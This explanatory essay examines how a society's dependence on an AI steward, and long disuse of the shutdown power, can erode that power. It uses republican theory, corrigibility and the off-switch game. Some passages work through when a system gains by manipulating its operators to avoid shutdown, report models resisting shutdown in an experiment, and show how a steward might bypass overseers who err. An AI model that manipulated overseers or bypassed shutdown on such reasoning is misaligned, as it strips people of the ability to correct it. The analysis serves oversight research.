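# How dependence and disuse can erode the power to shut down an AI steward

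## What it means to hold the power to shut down an AI steward

An AI steward is an AI system that a society entrusts with running important parts of that society for its people's benefit. Shutdown power is the ability of human institutions to stop, override or replace the steward. This power matters because it addresses an old complaint about kind rulers, that a ruler people cannot remove is still their master, even one who looks after them well. If people can switch the steward off, it seems to be their servant instead.

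That answer assumes that the switch will work when somebody wants to use it. But the power to shut down a steward can erode even if the law stays in force and the steward is willing to stop. It can erode through dependence, the extent to which a society would lose what it needs if the steward stopped, or through disuse, a long period in which nobody exercises or tests the control.

In a hypothetical city, an AI steward decides how much water each district gets, how to share out electricity on a cold evening, and which hospital takes the next patient. It does this well and treats the residents fairly. The elected council may shut it down by majority vote, and there is a working switch for doing so.

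### The kindly master

Whether the residents are free depends on what freedom is. On the view that Isaiah Berlin made standard in the twentieth century, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, so these residents count as free. Republicans (named after the Roman republic, not any modern party) disagree, because they understand freedom as the absence of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out one of their stock examples, a slave whose well-meaning master may whip him whenever he likes but in practice leaves him alone. If freedom is only non-interference, this slave has a good deal of it, and a slave who learns to read his master's moods becomes freer as he gets better at staying out of trouble. Republicans conclude that defining freedom as non-interference is a mistake.

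Philip Pettit, who did most to revive the view, offered a replacement in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. A party with this capacity dominates even if it never interferes. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the judgement of whoever interferes, who need not consult the interests or opinions of the people affected. It need not be random or cruel. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a clearer label for the same idea.

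Interference includes more than force. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also counts removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The city's steward can do most of that. It can remove an option by refusing a bed this month for a hip operation, or make one more burdensome by letting a bakery open only if it runs its ovens at night. The steward never does so unfairly, but residents still need its permission. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes open doors with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them, so that people walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them.

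Pettit holds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power to interfere, and allocation software may not be aware of anything. Even if it isn't, the complaint of domination still holds. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, locates the domination in the people who develop and deploy AI systems in sectors such as healthcare, because they make decisions that users and the wider public have little ability to contest. In the city, the uncontrolled will might be the steward's, its vendor's, or a mixture of the two, and a council that can switch the system off has some control over either.

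### Shutdown as an outside control

Republican theorists hold that a power to interfere is not domination when the people subject to it control it. In their example, Andrea gives Bob the key to a drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. If she begs for it at midnight and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. He would dominate her if he refused out of his own concern for her health. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) uses Pettit's work to derive the rule that a will to interfere avoids being dominating only if something outside that will controls it. The powerful party's kindness or moral conviction does not count, because that party could abandon either.

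This is why the council's switch matters more to a republican than the steward's good record. In Pettit's account of the state, citizens restrain their government through elections and by contesting its acts in the courts, the media and the streets. The possibility of removing the government backs up these checks. Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, calls citizens' capacity to overthrow a government the ultimate check on its power. Shutdown is the nearest equivalent for a steward, and it gives the residents some protection that does not depend on the steward's character.

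Residents control the steward only as far as they control the council, which holds the switch. Simpson takes this kind of worry further. He argues that a people strong enough to check its government is also strong enough to dominate any single citizen, so nobody who lives in society can have republican freedom. If he is right, the problem affects every republic, not just a city with a steward. Pettit sets a more modest standard, which is that citizens who lose out should have good reason to think it was tough luck and not ill will. A resident whose hospital loses beds might reasonably think so if a council she helped elect could have reversed the decision but let it stand after a fair hearing.

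Republicans also differ over what counts as control. On a procedural reading, rules are enough if they are effective and everyone knows them, so a steward under published allocation rules might not dominate anybody, provided that something keeps those rules effective under pressure. On a democratic reading, the people affected must do the controlling, directly or indirectly, which is hard without some power to correct or remove the steward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a master can be made less of a master only by curbing his arbitrary power or his subjects' dependency on him. An off switch curbs the steward's power but does not reduce people's dependency on it.

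### What corrigibility adds

A shutdown switch is of little use if the AI system works to keep people away from it. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion with four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

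A small calculation from their paper shows why this is hard to build. Suppose the designers give the system one score for doing its job while nobody presses the button, and a fixed score for shutting down once somebody does. With invented numbers, let the job be worth 100 and shutdown 20, with an even chance of a press. The system can expect 60. Now let it spend 5 points on talking the operators round, which cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. It can expect 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20, or 87.5, so it talks them round. In general the manipulation pays whenever

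δ(v − c) > pχ

where c is the shutdown score, χ the cost of the manipulation, v the job's score after that cost, p the chance of staying on without manipulation, and δ the amount by which manipulation raises that chance. Here the left side is 30 and the right side 2.5. Raise the shutdown score to 200 and the temptation reverses: the system now gains by provoking a press. Setting the two scores equal removes both temptations in this simple case, but Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

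How far real systems resist shutdown is a separate, unsettled question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a set of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all now older models) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. However, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that the evidence falls well short of showing that models would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

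Corrigibility fits awkwardly into the republican view. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the paradox that a corrigible superintelligent agent accepts constraints it could overcome. Such an agent looks like the kindly master, except that it holds back out of deference rather than kindness. There may be a narrow exception, since on Simpson's reading Pettit lets an internal check count if it makes the agent unable to act, as a phobia does. A steward that could not form the wish to resist might therefore qualify, but one that obeys because it judges obedience right would not. Either way, corrigibility is no substitute for an outside control, because it means only that the steward will not resist when the council tries to shut it down.

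It also does not settle who is entitled to give the order. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that updates could turn a corrigible system towards narrow private interests, so it recommends care over who may make them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, and a submissive one, which follows any instruction.

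### Stopping, overriding and replacing

Even if the city's steward is fully corrigible, the council still has to decide what it wants to do to the steward, because "shutdown" can mean several different acts.

Overriding the steward means leaving it running but replacing one of its decisions with a human one. For example, the council might send water to the east side tonight, regardless of what the steward had planned. An override takes little effort, and the council can reverse it in the morning. But overrides help only with errors that someone can identify individually. If every allocation slightly disfavored the poorer districts, the steward's bias would remain however many decisions the council overrode.

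Stopping the steward ends all its decisions, so someone else must be allocating the water by the next morning. Replacing it means permanently giving its job to another system or a human staff. Replacement is slow, but it is what a council with a lasting grievance wants. A council that can stop the steward but can't replace it will eventually have to turn it back on.

The council might also shut down only part of the steward. It could have staff manage hospital beds again while the steward keeps running water and power, which is less risky and teaches the staff something. Whether this is possible depends on how the steward is built. Hospitals need water and electricity, and if one program trades all three off against each other, taking beds away from it may disrupt water and power. A by-law that lets the council "shut down the steward" doesn't specify whether the council can shut down only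 part of it.

### What a usable control needs

A formal control is one that exists in law or in hardware, whatever it would cost to use. A usable control is one that its holders could exercise in time, with effect, at a cost they would accept. The council has a formal control from the day it passes the by-law and an engineer fits the switch. For a usable one it needs five things:

- authority, meaning a power to order the stop that officials, the vendor and the courts would recognise when the order came;
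- technical means: a switch, passwords and procedures that really halt the system, including any copy running elsewhere;
- knowledge of when to act, which takes enough understanding of the steward's work to spot a bad allocation while there is still time to do something about it;
- a fallback, that is, people, equipment or other systems able to take over the water, the power and the beds;
- a bearable cost. Even with a fallback some things will go worse for a while. The shutdown cost is the total loss from stopping, including the time needed to restore services by other means, and how much of it the council would accept depends on what the steward has done.

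*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. It classes a malfunctioning stop button as a "pseudo-option", something that only seems to give its holder influence. On a strict reading, causal power requires an action that averts the risk, so even a working button may not be enough. If shutting down the steward also stops the pumps, pressing the button creates a new danger.

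*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. By that definition, a council that can halt its AI steward but cannot get water to the taps without it has lost control of its city, even though it still controls the steward.

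### How the control fails without resistance

Dependence erodes the fallback and makes the consequences of a shutdown harder to bear. Because the steward performs well, the city stops training dispatchers, scraps its hand-operated valves, and builds a new district where the water pressure holds only if something rebalances the network every minute. Each of these is a reasonable saving. Ten years later, the by-law still stands, the switch works, and the council understands when to use it, but shutting down the steward would leave half the city without water. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same drift across a whole economy, where small, apparently sensible decisions deepen dependence and still more AI is needed to keep pace with operations that AI already runs.

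Disuse erodes the authority to shut down the steward, the technical means of doing it, and the knowledge of when to do it. Suppose instead that the city kept a full human staff in readiness and could manage without the steward, but nobody has ordered or rehearsed a shutdown for thirty years. The vendor's lawyers may now argue that the power has lapsed. The person who had the password has retired. No serving councillor has ever challenged an allocation, so none of them is sure how to recognise a wrong one.

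The effects of dependence and disuse overlap somewhat. A fallback can also decay from disuse, because reserve staff who never run the waterworks forget how. And a council that gets all its information about the steward from the steward lacks independent knowledge because of its dependence. The two processes also reinforce each other, since people are reluctant to rehearse a disruptive shutdown, and without rehearsal the fallback gets worse.

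People can lose the power to shut down an AI steward even if the AI never resists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and writers on gradual disempowerment apply the same argument to civilisation as a whole. But delegation alone does not prove that people have lost control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

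A corrigible steward would help somewhat, but perhaps not much. It would report a broken switch, but it is less clear that it would warn the council against laying off the last dispatcher. On a generous reading, the condition that it preserve people's ability to shut it down might require that warning. But Soares and colleagues wrote the condition with the system's own modifications and successors in mind, and here the council makes the layoff, acting within its rights and on a sensible budget.

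## How dependence limits what a threat of shutdown can prevent

The worry that people might become unable to do without a machine is older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators that once let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds. Each attendant knows a small part of the Machine and nobody understands all of it, so people are helpless when it starts to fail and the Mending Apparatus fails too. Forster's Machine breaks down by itself, and the question of switching one off came later. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a prediction that people would drift into such dependence on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The prediction was written by Theodore Kaczynski,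 the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, thought him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. In 2023, after British Foreign Office officials asked whether one could just unplug a dangerous AI, Oliver Sourbut wrote about "un-unpluggability" and listed dependence among six causes of it. He expected dependence, emotional as well as economic, to be the first of these to cause trouble.

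Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied the idea to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people both because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. That objection is fair for a forecast about civilisation, but the narrower argument about shutdown does not require the assumption, because a city can depend heavily on a system that never improves again.

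### Power as the other side of dependence

How much control does dependence take away? The sociologist Richard Emerson offered a way to think about this. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so calling someone powerful means little until one adds over whom. His central equation is

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The left side is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The right side is B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B cares about the things A controls and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. For example, an employee with a second job offer nearby depends less on their employer than one whose only other offer means a long commute.

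In the city whose AI steward allocates water, power and hospital beds, residents care a great deal about water. Once the council has laid off the dispatchers and scrapped the hand-operated valves, residents can get it only through the steward. The steward, or whoever controls it, therefore has a lot of power over them by both parts of Emerson's formula.

The steward also depends on the city for electricity and data, and its vendor depends on the city's fees. Emerson subtracts one party's power from the other's to find who has the advantage. A vendor that serves four hundred other cities can afford to lose this one's fees. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues implies that the systems people rely on will need people less. A waterworks that ran on human labour needed workers, who could strike or refuse an order, but one run by a steward does not need them. Residents thus lose some of their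 other leverage just as shutdown, which they still have, becomes more disruptive.

Emerson expected the weaker party to respond, and he listed four ways it could restore the balance. It can want the goods less, find other sources, give the stronger party a larger stake in the relation, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go. He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which people change their values until the stronger party's demands hurt less, but the imbalance remains. Forster's characters do this when they stop complaining about stinking bathwater and the gasping sighs that spoil their music. Residents who get used to a worse hospital queue do it too, and their council will then underrate the harm that a shutdown could end.

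Emerson's equation omits what it costs the powerful party to use its power. The economist John Harsanyi included it. His *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining* (1962) argues that an adequate measure of A's power over B must contain both the cost to A of acquiring or using the power and the cost to B of refusing to comply. He called the second cost the strength of A's power. Rausser and Swinnen credit him with bringing game theory to a subject that only sociologists had studied until then.

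A council that carries out a threat to shut down its steward bears the shutdown cost, but the steward may lose nothing by being off. The threat could not influence a steward that scores shutdown and continued operation equally, as in the case Soares and colleagues considered. The switch would then protect residents only if somebody used it to end the harm. The threat might still influence the vendor, which has a contract to lose and can retrain the steward.

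### How large a departure goes unanswered

Suppose the council expects the steward's departures from the city's wishes to do total harm h if it keeps running, and expects that stopping it would do harm C. A rational council stops the steward only if h is greater than C, so the steward can do harm up to C without being shut down for it. Even if the steward has no bad motive, a biased allocation rule, a favour to one of the vendor's other clients or an old programming error can continue for years if the total harm stays below C.

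To see what C consists of, let a faithful steward be worth B a year to the city and the best available substitute A a year. Changing over costs T, once, and the council looks N years ahead. A steward whose departures cost d a year delivers B − d. Stopping it is worthwhile if

N·A − T > N·(B − d)

which rearranges to

d > (B − A) + T/N

The yearly margin is the steward's lead over the best substitute, B − A, plus the loss from the changeover, T, divided by the number of years the council cares about, N. Over the whole period, the margin adds up to C = N(B − A) + T.

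In an invented example, the steward is worth 100 million a year, the substitute is worth 90 million, and changing over costs 60 million. A council that looks twenty years ahead spreads that cost over twenty years, at 3 million a year, so it will tolerate departures of up to 10 + 3, or 13 million a year. A councillor who looks only as far as an election in three years spreads it over three, at 20 million a year, and will tolerate up to 10 + 20, or 30 million. The margin more than doubles even though the city and the steward are the same.

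Doubt about whether the steward is doing harm further widens the range of harm that a threat of shutdown can't prevent. If the council thinks there is a probability q that the steward is doing harm H, and that otherwise it is doing none, the expected harm is qH. The council acts only if this exceeds C, the loss from shutdown, which means H must exceed C/q. If q is one in four, the suspected harm has to be more than four times the loss from shutdown. A steward that is hard to understand can therefore do more harm without being shut down than an equally indispensable one whose workings everyone can follow.

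If the council threatens to shut the steward down over a smaller harm, the vendor has reason to doubt the threat, because it can estimate C as well as the council can and will see that a shutdown would leave the city worse off. This problem is smaller for a council that considers long-term effects. If one disruptive shutdown would improve the vendor's conduct for decades, the council should count that benefit, and may sensibly act over a harm that would not justify the disruption by itself. Angry voters may also force a shutdown that does more harm than it prevents. The margin describes how much harm the holders of the switch would tolerate if they acted only on such calculations, and real holders might tolerate more or less.

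### Putting a price on the off switch

A simple game shows how quickly the protection shrinks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or presses the off switch. Being off is worth 0.

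A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. The robot therefore does well to wait, because the human will block the bad actions. It has a reason to wait because it is uncertain about U. If it already knew U, it would learn nothing from the human's choice.

Let U follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, since good and bad actions cancel out. Waiting is worth about 0.40 on average, because the human shuts the robot down when U is negative, which replaces those values with zero. The difference is both the value that human oversight adds and the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the same situation with a technique named after Harsanyi, in which an imaginary player called Nature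 first draws U and the human sees the result.

Shutdown is free in the original game. The extension that follows is not part of the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It keeps everything else the same and lets shutdown pay −C instead of 0. The human now presses the switch only if U is below −C. An action worth between −C and 0 does harm, but less harm than stopping, so the human lets it through. The expected value of oversight becomes

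V(C) = E[max(U, −C)] − E[U] = φ(C) − C·Φ(−C)

where φ(C) is the height of the bell curve at C and Φ(−C) is the chance that U falls below −C.

| Shutdown cost C | Human shuts down | Human tolerates a harmful action | Expected value of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of cases | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 34% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2% | 48% | 0.008 |

Half of all proposed actions are harmful in every row, because the steward doesn't change. At a cost of 1, the human stops fewer than a third of the harmful ones. Oversight would be worth 0.40 if shutdown had no cost. The harmful actions that the human tolerates reduce that by 0.16, and the cost of the shutdowns that do happen reduces it by another 0.16, which leaves 0.08. At a cost of 2, oversight keeps only about a fiftieth of the 0.40, even though the switch works perfectly and the human knows exactly what each action would do.

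C is in the same units as U, so a cost of 2 means twice the standard deviation of the steward's actions. The result also depends on how common disasters are, and the bell curve makes them rare. A Laplace distribution, which has the same spread but more extreme values, gives oversight a value of 0.021 when C is 2, about two and a half times the value under the bell curve. When C is high, the switch is still worth having as insurance against catastrophe, but it does very little to prevent ordinary mistreatment.

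The shrinking number has a second consequence, for the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot has less reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. A high shutdown cost makes much smaller failings matter. Suppose the human sometimes presses the switch by mistake, whatever U is, with probability ε. Waiting is then worth (1 − ε)V − εC, and it beats acting at once only if

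ε < V/(V + C)

If shutdown causes no loss, the robot does better to wait at any error rate below 100 per cent. With a loss of 1, waiting is better only if the error rate is below 7.7 per cent, and with a loss of 2, only if it is below 0.4 per cent. At a loss of 2, a steward that cared only about the residents' welfare and reasoned as this robot does would bypass a council that pressed the switch wrongly once in two hundred decisions. Dependence can thus give even a benevolent steward a reason to resist shutdown, unless it is built to accept shutdown whatever its own calculation.

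The game covers a single decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated play for later work. Repetition matters a lot in a real city, because each year's decisions change how much harm a shutdown would do the next year.

### What raises and lowers the cost

The most direct way to lower the shutdown cost C is to have a good substitute. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a fallback has to be independent of the failure it is there to cover. A second steward built on the same underlying model could take over if a data centre burned down. But if the council wanted to stop the first steward because the model favours rich districts, the second would favour them too, so C would still be high.

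The time a changeover takes matters as much as the quality of what comes after it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a scenario in which AI systems destabilise the power grid and countries pull them out of critical infrastructure, after which public services get worse and unrest grows. It uses the "value of lost load", the loss from each unit of electricity that customers want and don't get, which it puts at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, based on outages of 8 to 16 hours. A city of a million people might use 10,000 megawatt-hours a day. If stopping the steward left a tenth of that unserved, each day would cost $10 million to $15 million. A five-day disruption would cost at most $75 million. If the staff needed three months to learn to balance the grid by hand, the cost would be around $1 billion, not counting the effects on hospitals. Rates for short outages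 may not hold over three months, but the cost clearly grows with every day the staff need.

Partial shutdown does less harm than full shutdown because it leaves some of the steward's work alone. Suppose stopping the whole steward would do 100 units of harm, and taking back control of hospital beds would do 8. If the steward's handling of beds does 10 units of harm, a council that can only stop the whole steward will leave it running, but one with a separate switch for beds will use it. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly suggests that governments that want to restrain AI development let existing systems keep running, so that they give up less. Both approaches depend on someone having built the system in separable parts.

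Shutting down a steward does more harm when people have lost their fallbacks, and that loss can start early. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks a steward will be running the grid in ten years has little reason to train as a grid operator now, so the number of people who could replace the steward may fall before it arrives. Rebuilding skills may also take longer than losing them, as in the model of human skill in *The enrichment paradox* (2026).

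In the earlier example, the steward was worth 100 a year and the substitute 90, so the margin was 10, apart from changeover costs. If the substitute's worth decays to 40, the margin grows to 60. The steward could then deliver 45 a year, half of what the substitute could once have provided, and the council would still be better off keeping it. The council need not have made a mistake in any single year to reach this point, because each year it compared the steward with the substitute it had that year.

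Shutting down an AI that people depend on harms them, whether they switch it off or it does so itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI system the top goal of shutting itself down, and notes that people might depend on it to survive by the time it succeeded. The council would not have to fight such a system to turn it off, but someone would still have to run the pumps in its place.

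Decision-makers also consider losses that the city as a whole wouldn't suffer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering to list ways that people can lose control of AI systems. In one, the people in charge recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. They may depend on it economically or operationally, because shutdown would lose revenue or disrupt services. They may also depend on it politically, because powerful investors object to shutdown, or psychologically, because they have staked their reputations on the project. A councillor who campaigned for the steward will have more to lose from a shutdown than a resident does. Governments deciding whether to close a failing bank have faced a similar mix of public and private losses.

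### Who has to agree to stop it

The discussion so far has treated the council as a single person weighing one set of losses. In practice, a shutdown benefits some people and harms others, so it is unclear who "we" are in the claim "we can always switch it off."

Suppose the steward's bias does a harm of 30 to two of the city's seven districts, and a shutdown would do a harm of 20, spread over the other five. The city as a whole would gain 10 by shutting it down, but if each district has one vote and follows its own interest, the motion fails by five votes to two. The five districts understand the harm from the bias, but they don't suffer it, and they would have the evening power cuts after a shutdown.

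Agencies that decide separately can also all keep the steward when they would all be better off dropping it. Suppose four agencies (water, power, hospitals and transport) each decide whether to drop the steward. An agency that drops it loses 5, but also weakens the steward's hold on the city, which benefits each of the four agencies by 3. Each agency therefore does better by keeping the steward, whatever the others do. If all four keep it, each gets nothing. If all four dropped it, each would gain 12 and lose 5, ending up 7 ahead.

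Each agency also has a reason to let another leave first. The first to leave must find retired operators, write new procedures and discover which of them don't work, while the second can copy the results. But the longer they all wait, the fewer retired operators will be able to help.

Competition between firms and between countries makes it harder to reduce dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a firm that keeps strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that hand more decisions to AI, and may go out of business. They say states face similar pressure in defence and economic planning. If they are right, a country might agree that everyone should depend less on AI stewards but still refuse to go first, because its neighbours would gain on it during the changeover.

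Emerson proposed that a weak party facing a strong one join a coalition that acts as a single party. The four agencies can easily form one, because the council can order them all to leave on the same day. Countries have no council above them and would need a treaty that each trusted the others to keep. Moving the decision to a higher authority carries a risk that Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If cities give a national government the power of shutdown so that no city can hold out, they come to rely on that government, which may have a steward of its own.

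### When the steward doesn't use the margin

This reasoning puts an upper limit on what the steward could do without being stopped, but it doesn't predict that the steward will go that far. A steward that wants what the residents want won't use this freedom, so even if shutting it down would be very disruptive, that does them no harm in practice. Emerson thought unequal relations encourage the stronger party to use its advantage, but his stronger parties were people and groups who wanted things from the weaker ones, like a lender with many borrowers and no competitors. A steward may want nothing from the city, but its vendor probably does, so it is more natural to look for Emerson's effect in the vendor's conduct.

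High benefits also make it hard to tell a trapped society from a satisfied one. If the steward's actions in the extended off-switch game have an average value of μ instead of 0, the chance of a shutdown and the value of oversight depend only on the sum μ + C, where C is the human's loss from a shutdown. A good steward with μ = 1 and C = 0 is shut down in 16 per cent of cases, and so is a mediocre one with μ = 0 and C = 1. Oversight is worth 0.08 in both. Anyone who counted only shutdowns would see no difference, yet the human who loses nothing by shutting down stops every harmful action, while the other lets two out of three through.

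A council can therefore have an excellent reason for never shutting down its steward. Suppose the steward improves until it is worth 150 a year while the substitute stays at 90. The margin is 60, the same as when the steward was worth 100 and the substitute had decayed to 40. A steward that used the whole margin would leave residents with 90 in the first case and 40 in the second. The value of the substitute protects residents, so a council that wants to know how exposed it is should find out what its dispatchers could deliver tomorrow, not how much a shutdown would cost.

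Keeping the substitute good costs money every year, and the expense isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the dispatchers and hand valves cost 8 a year, and without them the substitute's value would fall from 90 to 40. That difference of 50 matters only if the steward goes bad. If the council puts the chance of a bad steward in any year at one in ten, the dispatchers and valves are worth 5 a year, which is less than they cost, so it should give them up. If it puts the chance at one in five, they are worth 10 a year and it should keep them.

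## Does a control that is too costly to use still prevent domination?

A council that has scrapped its hand valves and let its dispatchers go still has a working off switch. But using it would leave much of the city without water, so the steward could stray far from the residents' wishes before a shutdown became worthwhile. Even if the steward might never do so, republican theorists would still ask whether it dominates the residents. The answer depends on whether a switch counts as control when using it would be ruinous.

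### A master nobody could overthrow

Sparrow considers a case in which people have no switch at all. He takes it from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that people might never get control back from computers and might, if lucky, be kept as pets. Many researchers hope to make such machines friendly. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets, even if the machines let them do as they liked.

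Sparrow considers two ways to avoid this domination. A friendly AI might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as civil servants do for a parliament. But citizens can check a government that fails to persuade them, whereas writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligent machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Designers might instead guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone, but it would still be able to if it did want to. Only an AI unable to act against people's interests would leave them free, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one. He also thinks that fixing the AI's motives would be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

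Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, grants that such a machine would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. He applies Sparrow's argument to God. Nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal, and God's goodness would not give people any control. If Sparrow is right, people who value freedom should hope that God does not exist, a surprising implication for a theory of freedom.

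Luck avoids the problem by denying that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. If a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, the attack succeeds, but if it can, it stops the attack. The future in which it can is better, though the AI dominates people in it. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, as much as they can have while somebody remains able to step in for the right reasons.

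The alien example is persuasive about interference that protects others, but less so about interference with a resident who wants a hip operation and threatens nobody. Luck also says he isn't confident that a superintelligent AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. God is good by definition, but the residents have to judge the steward by its record, so they would want an off switch in case they judged wrongly.

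Unlike Sparrow's machine, the city's steward can be stopped by a council vote, so neither Sparrow's argument nor Luck's reply settles the steward's case.

### Why the switch might still count

Republican political theorists treat power as a capacity. A kind master dominates his slave even if he never uses the whip, so a council could presumably control its steward for fifty years without using the shutdown switch. Severe consequences do not by themselves remove a capacity. A family can sell its house even if it would then have nowhere to live.

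A threat can also deter when nobody expects its holder to carry it out. Suppose a vendor could earn 1 million by tilting the city's allocations towards another client, but would lose 200 million if the city dropped it. If it thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of being caught and shut down, its expected loss is 2 million, which is more than it would gain, so it leaves the allocations alone. A coldly rational council would tolerate so small a favour rather than wreck the city, but the vendor can't be sure the council will be that rational.

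If freedom is partly a question of risk, a shutdown switch can give residents some freedom even if it would be foolish to press it. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde, 2024) describes people as unfree, on the republican theory, if they face a risk of arbitrary interference. The switch would help by making such interference less likely, though it deters only conduct that somebody might notice.

Finally, the residents may keep the steward because they like what it does. Someone who stays in a happy marriage isn't a captive just because leaving would be painful. Similarly, a council has exercised control if it compared the steward with a good alternative and chose to keep it. It is harder to say that a council has exercised control if it had no alternative to consider.

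### Control with slack reins

Pettit calls control held in reserve "virtual control." A rider who lets a horse wander where it likes still controls it, because the rider is watching and will pull on the reins if it strays. Pulling on the reins takes almost no effort or risk. If every pull threw horse and rider into a ravine, the rider would pull only to avoid something worse, and the horse would otherwise choose the route.

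Pettit builds readiness and low cost into his descriptions of domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes his requirement that no doorkeeper be able to close a door "more or less without cost". Simpson quotes another passage, in which a capacity to interfere compromises freedom only if it is "more or less ready to be exercised". Both phrases concern the power to dominate, but it would be odd to ask less of the power to prevent domination. If a master could whip his slave only by burning down his own house, he would have little power over the slave, and by the same standard a council that can discipline its steward only by cutting off its own water has little control over it.

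Pettit also distinguishes between its being possible *for* someone to do a thing now and its being possible *that* they will become able to do it. Only the first is a power they have. The council can halt the steward this afternoon, so it has the power to stop the allocations. But if voters want more water sent to the east side and the steward won't take the instruction, the council would have to recruit and train people before it could send the water itself. It might become able to make the allocations, but it doesn't have that power now.

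In Pettit's account, a people acting together controls only the situations for which it has a ready plan. He rejects the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie's argument that subjects keep a despot in power by paying and obeying him, and so could bring him down by stopping. Pettit replies that people who each pay because they expect others to pay have no plan for all stopping at once. The city's residents likewise keep the steward running by paying their bills and following its schedules, but that does not mean they could stop it.

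Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add that a people can resist a bad government only if each protester can expect others to join in or approve. Protesters may not be able to expect this in a country where the government intimidates people, or where handouts and entertainment have made them indifferent to politics. A steward that ran the city well for decades could cause the same indifference without trying to.

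On this account the council's switch falls short, but "more or less without cost" can't be the right test for every check on power. Sparrow's ultimate check is overthrowing the government, and revolutions are ruinous. Republicans can count revolution as a check because citizens also have elections, courts and protests, which do much less damage and deal with most abuses. A ruinous off switch could play a similar role if the city also had appeals to a human official, a way to take back one service at a time, and overrides that caused little disruption, but not if the switch were all the council had.

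### The price of leaving

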